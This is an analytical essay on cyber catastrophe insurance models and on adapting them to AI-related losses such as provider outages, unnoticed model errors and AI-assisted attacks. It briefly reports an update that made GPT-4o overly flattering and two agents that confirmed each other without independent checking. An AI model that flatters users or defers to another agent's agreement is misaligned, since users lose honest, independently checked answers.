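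The biggest problem is in S2, which has twice as many claimants as S1 but only 42% more in total claims and a third more in business interruption claims. Limits and deductibles can't explain this, because they apply to each policy separately and don't change between versions. A shift towards smaller victims could explain some of it, but then claims should also be low relative to losses in X1, which has still more victims and a smaller US share of the economic loss. Instead, business interruption claims go from 14% of lost productivity and consumption in S1 to 10% in S2 and back to 14% in X1. Incident response claims follow the same pattern as a share of clean-up costs.

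If S2 had the same ratios as the other two versions, its insured losses would be about $19 billion instead of $14.5 billion. Insurers would then pay 12% of the economic loss, rather than the 9% at the bottom of the published range.

It is also unclear whether the industry totals use margin or revenue. In the appendix, insurers multiply by gross margin, but in the main text CyRiM states that business interruption "applies to revenue". Without the margin step, the retailer example gives $107 million in S1 rather than $33 million. If the industry estimate left that step out, the business interruption totals are much too high.

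### The 2024 malware model

The insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re modeled three attacks on a sample of 20,000 policies that resembles the worldwide cyber insurance market. The first attack spreads through a compromised update to widely used software, the second is a self-spreading worm, and the third targets industrial companies.

Georgiou reports insured losses of 200%, 247% and 92% of annual premiums. He takes annual premiums to be $14 billion, so the losses are about $28 billion, $35 billion and $13 billion. These figures cover only standalone cyber policies, so they leave out non-affirmative cover and lawsuits against directors.

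The most useful change is that outsiders can see where the infection rates come from. The companies split an attack into four steps and estimated how many policyholders each step would reach and how often it would succeed. For the worm and a company with middling security, the calculation is:

| Step | Exposed | Success rate | Companies still affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in by email | 75% | 35% | 26% |
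| Gaining administrator rights | 75% | 70% | 14% |
| Spreading to other machines | 70% | 80% | 8% |
| Disrupting the business | 100% | 85% | 6.6% |

The result is close to the 6% for large retailers in S1. But an insurer that disagrees with it can now change a particular step. For example, if better filters halved the success rate of the emails, the final rate would halve to 3.3%. Across the seven security ratings, which depend on industry and size, the worm's rate ranges from 1.2% to 17%.

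This structure also accounts for companies that stop an attack partway. In the row above, the worm gets into about 20% of companies without causing any interruption, three times the share that suffer one. These companies still have to pay for an investigation, and such partial losses make up 45% of the worm's insured loss. In the Bashe procedure, by contrast, a company either is infected or has no direct loss.

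Third, the 2024 model replaces Bashe's five fixed outage schedules with a continuous distribution of outage lengths for each security rating, in which a tenth of outages last more than twice the average. Long outages matter because large companies often buy cover in layers from several insurers. If the model assigned every company an average outage, an insurer that pays only for losses above $50 million would appear safe, even though long outages would reach its layer.

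The new model also has harsher outages and lower margins. A company with $365 million in revenue and a middling rating would lose the equivalent of six days' revenue to the worm, compared with 3.2 for the retailers above. But the model's gross margin for each industry is based on financial data from public companies, and the figure for retail is 28%. Using 28% instead of 40% in the retailer example cuts the S1 claims from $33 million to $18 million. The claims fall by 44%, more than the 30% fall in the margin, because the deductible stays the same.

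The two models differ most on contingent losses. In the Bashe procedure, the large retailers that suffer a supply-chain outage in S1 outnumber the infected ones by about seven to one. In the 2024 model, there are only a fifth as many indirect victims as direct ones, and each loses half as much from interruption, so contingent claims are 2% to 6% of that model's totals. Georgiou describes these two assumptions as subjective. An insurer has little basis for choosing between the two approaches.

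The 2024 model keeps the shortcut of multiplying by average infection rates. Georgiou acknowledges that this gives results that are too low for small portfolios, but argues that chance variation hardly matters for large ones. That argument assumes infections are independent once an attack is under way. If many policyholders share a weakness, as with the email filter above, chance variation still matters however large the portfolio is.

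The two models' similar results are weak evidence that either is right. Without liability and non-affirmative claims, X1 would cost insurers about 2.7 times annual premiums, and the worm costs 2.5 times. But the 2024 modelers knew of the Bashe report. To check that their scenarios were extreme enough, they used a calculation of how many companies an attack must hit to cost a full year's premiums. They also hoped to reassure investors that losses have a ceiling, which gave them a reason not to make the scenarios too extreme.

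### The market in 2026

Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts the cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025, close to the $16.4 billion that Swiss Re projects for 2026. The two reinsurers' growth forecasts differ more. Munich Re expects the market to reach about $28 billion by 2030, which would require growth of 13% a year from 2025, while Swiss Re projects a rise of only 4% in 2027, to $17.1 billion.

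Applying the old ratios to $16.4 billion gives a rough estimate of what similar attacks would cost insurers today. S1 would cost about $20 billion and X1 about $56 billion, both excluding non-affirmative business interruption, and the 2024 worm would cost about $41 billion. The regional split of premiums has hardly changed from what CyRiM assumed. North America accounts for about two-thirds and Europe for 21%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads*.

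The amount of cover a dollar of premium buys changes over time, but scaling by premiums assumes it is constant. Risk & Insurance reports that prices fell by roughly 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, so a dollar now buys about 21% more cover than in 2024. An insurer that held its premium income steady over those two years would face about 21% more in claims from the same attack.

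## Applying the method to losses caused by AI

AI researchers have used the general method behind Bashe, but apparently not the scenario. No AI paper found so far cites the Bashe report by name, and the two closest proposals draw on other exercises.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a US government programme for terrorism insurance. Each year, officials send insurers a detailed description of an attack that hasn't happened, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and the insurers estimate what they would pay. Carpenter and colleagues want to do this repeatedly for AI disasters. One team would write the scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. For each type of disaster:

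expected loss per year = expected events per year × average loss per event

Underwriters' estimates would supply the frequency that the Bashe scenario lacks. If underwriters gave a $100 billion disaster a 1-in-200 chance per year, it would add $0.5 billion to expected annual losses, which an analyst who looked only at past events would leave out. Using their estimates would also separate writing the scenario from setting its numbers, which the Cambridge team did together. But the mathematics assumes that the underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. That seems optimistic for disasters that have never happened, since nothing would correct a bias that all the underwriters share.

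*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Bashe. It calls for risk modellers to build AI catastrophe scenarios like those Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have built for cyber attacks. For this it cites the 2025 edition of Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios, not Bashe. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.

Insurers in the Lloyd's market must estimate their losses from a set list of events, and Lloyd's uses the estimates to monitor the market's total exposure. Most of the events are storms and earthquakes, but the list also includes cyber risks. CyberCube helped to design three cyber scenarios for it: a cloud outage, a power or infrastructure outage, and a major malware attack (Business Wire). In the 2023 edition, insurers could choose how to calculate their losses (Lloyd's, 2023). Bashe's appendix provides a calculation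 that they could use for the malware scenario.

### What an AI scenario needs

Trout and colleagues list what a usable AI scenario should contain. Bashe supplies only part of it:

| Item | Does Bashe supply it? |
|---|---|
| Definition of the event | Yes, in three versions |
| Probable maximum loss (the largest loss an insurer should realistically plan for) | Partly. X1 is severe, but CyRiM says it isn't an upper bound |
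| Loss from a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year event | No |
| How losses spread between policyholders | Partly. It has a supply-chain multiplier, but no map of shared suppliers |
| Attachment points (the loss at which a layer of cover starts to pay) | No, though insurers can apply their own to the results |
| Stop-loss cover (reinsurance that pays once total claims pass a set amount) | No |
| Retrocession (insurance for reinsurers) | No |
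| Capital used up by the event | Partly. Insurers can compare the claims with their capital |

The missing return period and the missing map of suppliers are serious gaps. The missing reinsurance terms matter less because insurers already know their own. How much the first two gaps matter depends on whether AI makes a malware attack worse or the AI itself fails.

### When AI strengthens a malware attack

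According to Artemis, CyberCube observes that insurers currently treat AI as a "force multiplier" within their existing loss models. Doing so would change the inputs to the Bashe calculation but not its steps. Guy Carpenter (2024) took this approach in a study with CyberCube that matched the stages of an attack to the parts of CyberCube's catastrophe model that AI might affect.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer a way to estimate the changes. They first estimate the annual loss from a type of attack without AI:

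annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They then ask how much AI raises each factor, given its scores on standard tests of security skills. Because the factors are multiplied together, the annual loss would slightly more than double if AI raised all four by 20%.

In Bashe, the infection rate and the loss per victim correspond to the last two factors. The first two determine how often attacks happen, which Bashe doesn't estimate because it assumes that one has happened. If every factor rose by 20%, an insurer that reran Bashe would therefore see the loss from an attack rise by 44%, but would miss the 44% rise in the frequency of attacks.

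Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios and found that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven. No single factor explained most of the increase. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario; the estimates for the other eight came from language models simulating experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so an insurer can use the structure of their models but would need its own figures.

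In discussing the attack surface, Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Such a model makes it less safe to assume, as S1 does, that an attack would work on only one operating system. The economic loss is 87% higher in S2 than in S1.

An insurer can estimate the infection rate by adjusting individual steps of the 2024 malware model. If AI raised the success rates of any two of the first three steps by a fifth each, the share of companies with middling security that suffer an interruption would rise from 6.6% to 9.4%.

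The Bashe calculation leaves out time to patch, the time a company takes to install a fix, because updating doesn't protect anyone in the scenario. That assumption seemed pessimistic in 2019 but is becoming more realistic. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 CyberCube paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, says the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation is falling from months to hours.

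Defenders have the same tools, though. Mozilla used Mythos to help ship 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025, and Anthropic gave operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model. If software makers find most flaws first and their customers install the fixes quickly, AI could shrink the attack surface. The number of flaws found therefore doesn't reliably predict the infection rate.

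The AI-assisted attacks recorded so far are also far smaller than Bashe. Laux and colleagues describe a case from early 2026 in which an unsophisticated criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries. The Bashe attack infects about 50,000 times as many devices. A steady rise in attacks the size of the 2026 case would be expensive, but insurers could respond by raising prices at the next renewal, which they can't do for a single event that hits thousands of customers in a week.

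### When a shared AI model fails

Trout and colleagues report that three foundation model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for about 80% of the market. If one of them suffers an outage or has to withdraw a model, many of its customers lose the same service at once. The Bashe procedure can represent this, but most of its inputs need a new meaning:

| Input in Bashe | Counterpart when a model fails |
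|---|---|
| Infection rate | Share of policyholders that depend on the provider |
| Replication rate | Share of each company's work that stops without the model |
| 30-day schedule of lost revenue | Length of the outage, or the time a company needs to switch |
| Business interruption cover | Contingent business interruption cover |
| Contagion multiplier | Losses at companies whose suppliers depend on the provider |

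Contingent claims were under 3% of the insured total in every version of Bashe, but here they would be most of it.

Take the same 1,000 large retailers as before, each with revenue of $1 million a day, a 40% gross margin and a $500,000 deductible. Suppose 300 of them depend on one provider, lose 20% of their revenue while its model is down, and have contingent cover for this. (The 300 and the 20% are illustrative assumptions.) Each loses $80,000 of margin per day:

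| Length of outage | Lost margin per retailer ($m) | Payout per retailer ($m) | Total claims ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 days | 0.80 | 0.30 | 90 |
| 20 days | 1.60 | 1.10 | 330 |
| 30 days | 2.40 | 1.90 | 570 |

The insurer pays nothing for the first six days. After that, claims rise by $24 million a day, so a 20-day outage costs it 3.5 times as much as a 10-day one. All 300 retailers lose the service together, so there is no infection rate to average over.

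The result depends heavily on how much revenue each retailer loses. In a 10-day outage, claims would be zero if the retailers lost 10% of their revenue and $330 million if they lost 40%. Insurers know little about how large this loss would be. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what the company uses it for, and that answers to a questionnaire soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks even the share of AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) that rely on the three big providers.

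Insurers could also owe nothing because of how their policies are worded. A retailer often buys an AI tool from a software company that pays the model provider, so a policy that covers only direct suppliers wouldn't cover an outage at the model provider. Some insurers now exclude large outages at model providers, and Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for risks that insurers can't yet handle.

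Long interruptions are possible. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and had to withdraw it after three days. It restored the model on 1 July, after what Laux and colleagues describe as several weeks of negotiation with the US government. The withdrawal probably caused few losses, because businesses had only three days to become dependent on the model. If a model that companies had used for a year were withdrawn for as long, the lower rows of the table would be more relevant.

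### The CrowdStrike precedent

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is the best real precedent for this kind of event. No attacker was involved, and otherwise unrelated companies lost the use of their computers at the same time because they shared a supplier. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses at Fortune 500 companies alone, an average of nearly $11 million across all 500. The total is about 9% of the direct loss in S1.

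CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, which is 7% to 28% of that $5.4 billion. The true insured share is lower, because the insured figure covers the whole world while the economic figure covers only 500 companies. The retailer example suggests one reason the share is low. If a company recovered within a few days, much or all of its loss would have fallen below the deductible.

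A failed AI model could cost insurers more than the CrowdStrike outage did. CrowdStrike's customers needed to get their existing systems running again, whereas a company that permanently loses its model has to rebuild its work around another one. That could take much longer than the six days after which the insurer in the example starts to pay.

### Whether this is an ordinary correlated loss

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dependence on a few model providers is a new kind of insurance problem. A hurricane has an outside cause and a measurable strength, so insurers can define the event and relate its strength to their losses, whereas a bad model update has no obvious scale of severity. The paper adds that the losses aren't independent, that the maximum loss grows without limit as the number of users grows, and that nobody would pay a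 premium high enough to cover it. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports a similar concern that existing methods struggle with such losses.

These are good reasons to doubt that insurers can price the risk, but they are weaker objections to a stress test. Bashe has no natural scale of severity either, and the Cambridge team simply specified three versions. Policy limits also cap any one insurer's losses. The 300 retailers with $10 million limits could claim at most $3 billion. That is a large sum, 33 times the claims from a 10-day outage, but an insurer can calculate it and decide whether to sell fewer policies.

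Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a major failure at a model provider caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage doesn't meet this condition, because CrowdStrike isn't a model provider, but it is some evidence against their view. But they also predict that insurers will respond with special limits and exclusions for provider failures before any government scheme appears, and the exclusions that Trout and colleagues describe fit this prediction.

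### Backup providers

A company that can switch to another model may lose very little. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup with a different provider, and that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. If 200 of the 300 retailers switched within a day, claims from a 10-day outage would fall from $90 million to $30 million.

Backups are probably the best reason to expect modest losses from a simple outage, but they may not work when many companies need them at once. If three providers had equal shares of the market and one failed, the other two would each need 50% more capacity to take on its customers. Many AI services also depend on the same cloud companies, three of which provide roughly 60% of the computing these services run on. An insurer should therefore ask whether a customer has tested its backup and what the backup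 depends on.

Backups would also not help against a weakness that all models share. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that exploit such weaknesses, but Trout and colleagues report that none has yet caused a major loss. They credit fast patching with keeping the risk down.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bashe's 30-day recovery schedule suits an outage, because everyone can see that something has stopped. But an AI model can also do harm while it appears to work normally. The loss then grows until someone finds the problem:

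loss = cost of errors per day × days until someone notices

Suppose a model update makes 300 retailers order slightly too much stock, at a cost of $5,000 a day each. After 200 days they have together lost $300 million, although no single day looked unusual. Business interruption cover might pay none of it, because the retailers' operations were never interrupted. Laux and colleagues warn that a company may have no cover if its AI harms only the company, while harm to its customers could lead to claims on several kinds of liability policy.

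It's hard to say how common such losses are. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, which includes none from model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. The incident data can't show whether drift does little harm or companies don't notice the harm it does. Users sometimes catch a bad change quickly. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o too flattering, and OpenAI reversed it after only a week.

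The 30-day schedule is therefore unsuitable here, but Bashe's second pass through older policies is still useful. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't explicitly cover it, similar to the share of NotPetya's insured loss that fell on policies without explicit cyber cover. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists possible AI claims on policies as different as aviation cover and accident cover, the latter for illness from contaminated drinking water.

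### Interactions among AI agents

Even a complete list of who depends on which model would not show how AI agents affect each other. Trout and colleagues compare the danger from these interactions to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other's sales and drive prices down. In one experiment they describe, two agents each correctly recognised a scam, but then treated their agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently.

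The Bashe calculation can't represent such feedback. An epidemic model like that of Hillairet and colleagues could in principle, but it would need an estimate of how strongly agents affect each other. Trout and colleagues concede that it's too early to estimate how often such failures will happen or how bad they will be, so for now any figure for these losses would be close to a guess. They believe that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

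### From billions to trillions

Trout and colleagues claim that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US several trillion dollars of output over five years. With Bashe's contagion multiplier of about 0.45, the same damage would cause a total loss of only about $145 billion. If "several trillion" means $3 trillion, their estimate is about 20 times as large.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Bashe estimate covers about a month of lost revenue and its effects on trading partners. Trout and colleagues also include companies abandoning AI, investors pulling out and insurers suddenly withdrawing cover.

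But their evidence for trillions is thin. They rely on two older Cambridge cyber scenarios, from 2014 and 2015, which are themselves hypothetical. Their main historical example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers did withdraw terrorism cover. By their own figures, the attacks caused about $56 billion in direct loss of life and property and about $150 billion in total losses, a ratio of 2.7. Applying that ratio to $100 billion of direct damage gives $270 billion. (They argue that the total would have been considerably higher without government help.)

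A total in the trillions is more plausible if the failure stops something that almost every business needs. For example, Lloyd's (2023) put the global loss in its payments-system scenario at $3.5 trillion. AI models may become that essential, but a company that can still trade without its AI model is much better off than one that can't receive payments.

The size of the multiplier matters less for an insurer's claims than it seems, because ordinary policies don't pay for a recession or a fall in AI investment. An insurer could still suffer from both. Trout and colleagues point out that a market crash would reduce the value of its investments. It would then have less capital just as the claims arrived. The Bashe procedure would not show this because it calculates only the claims.
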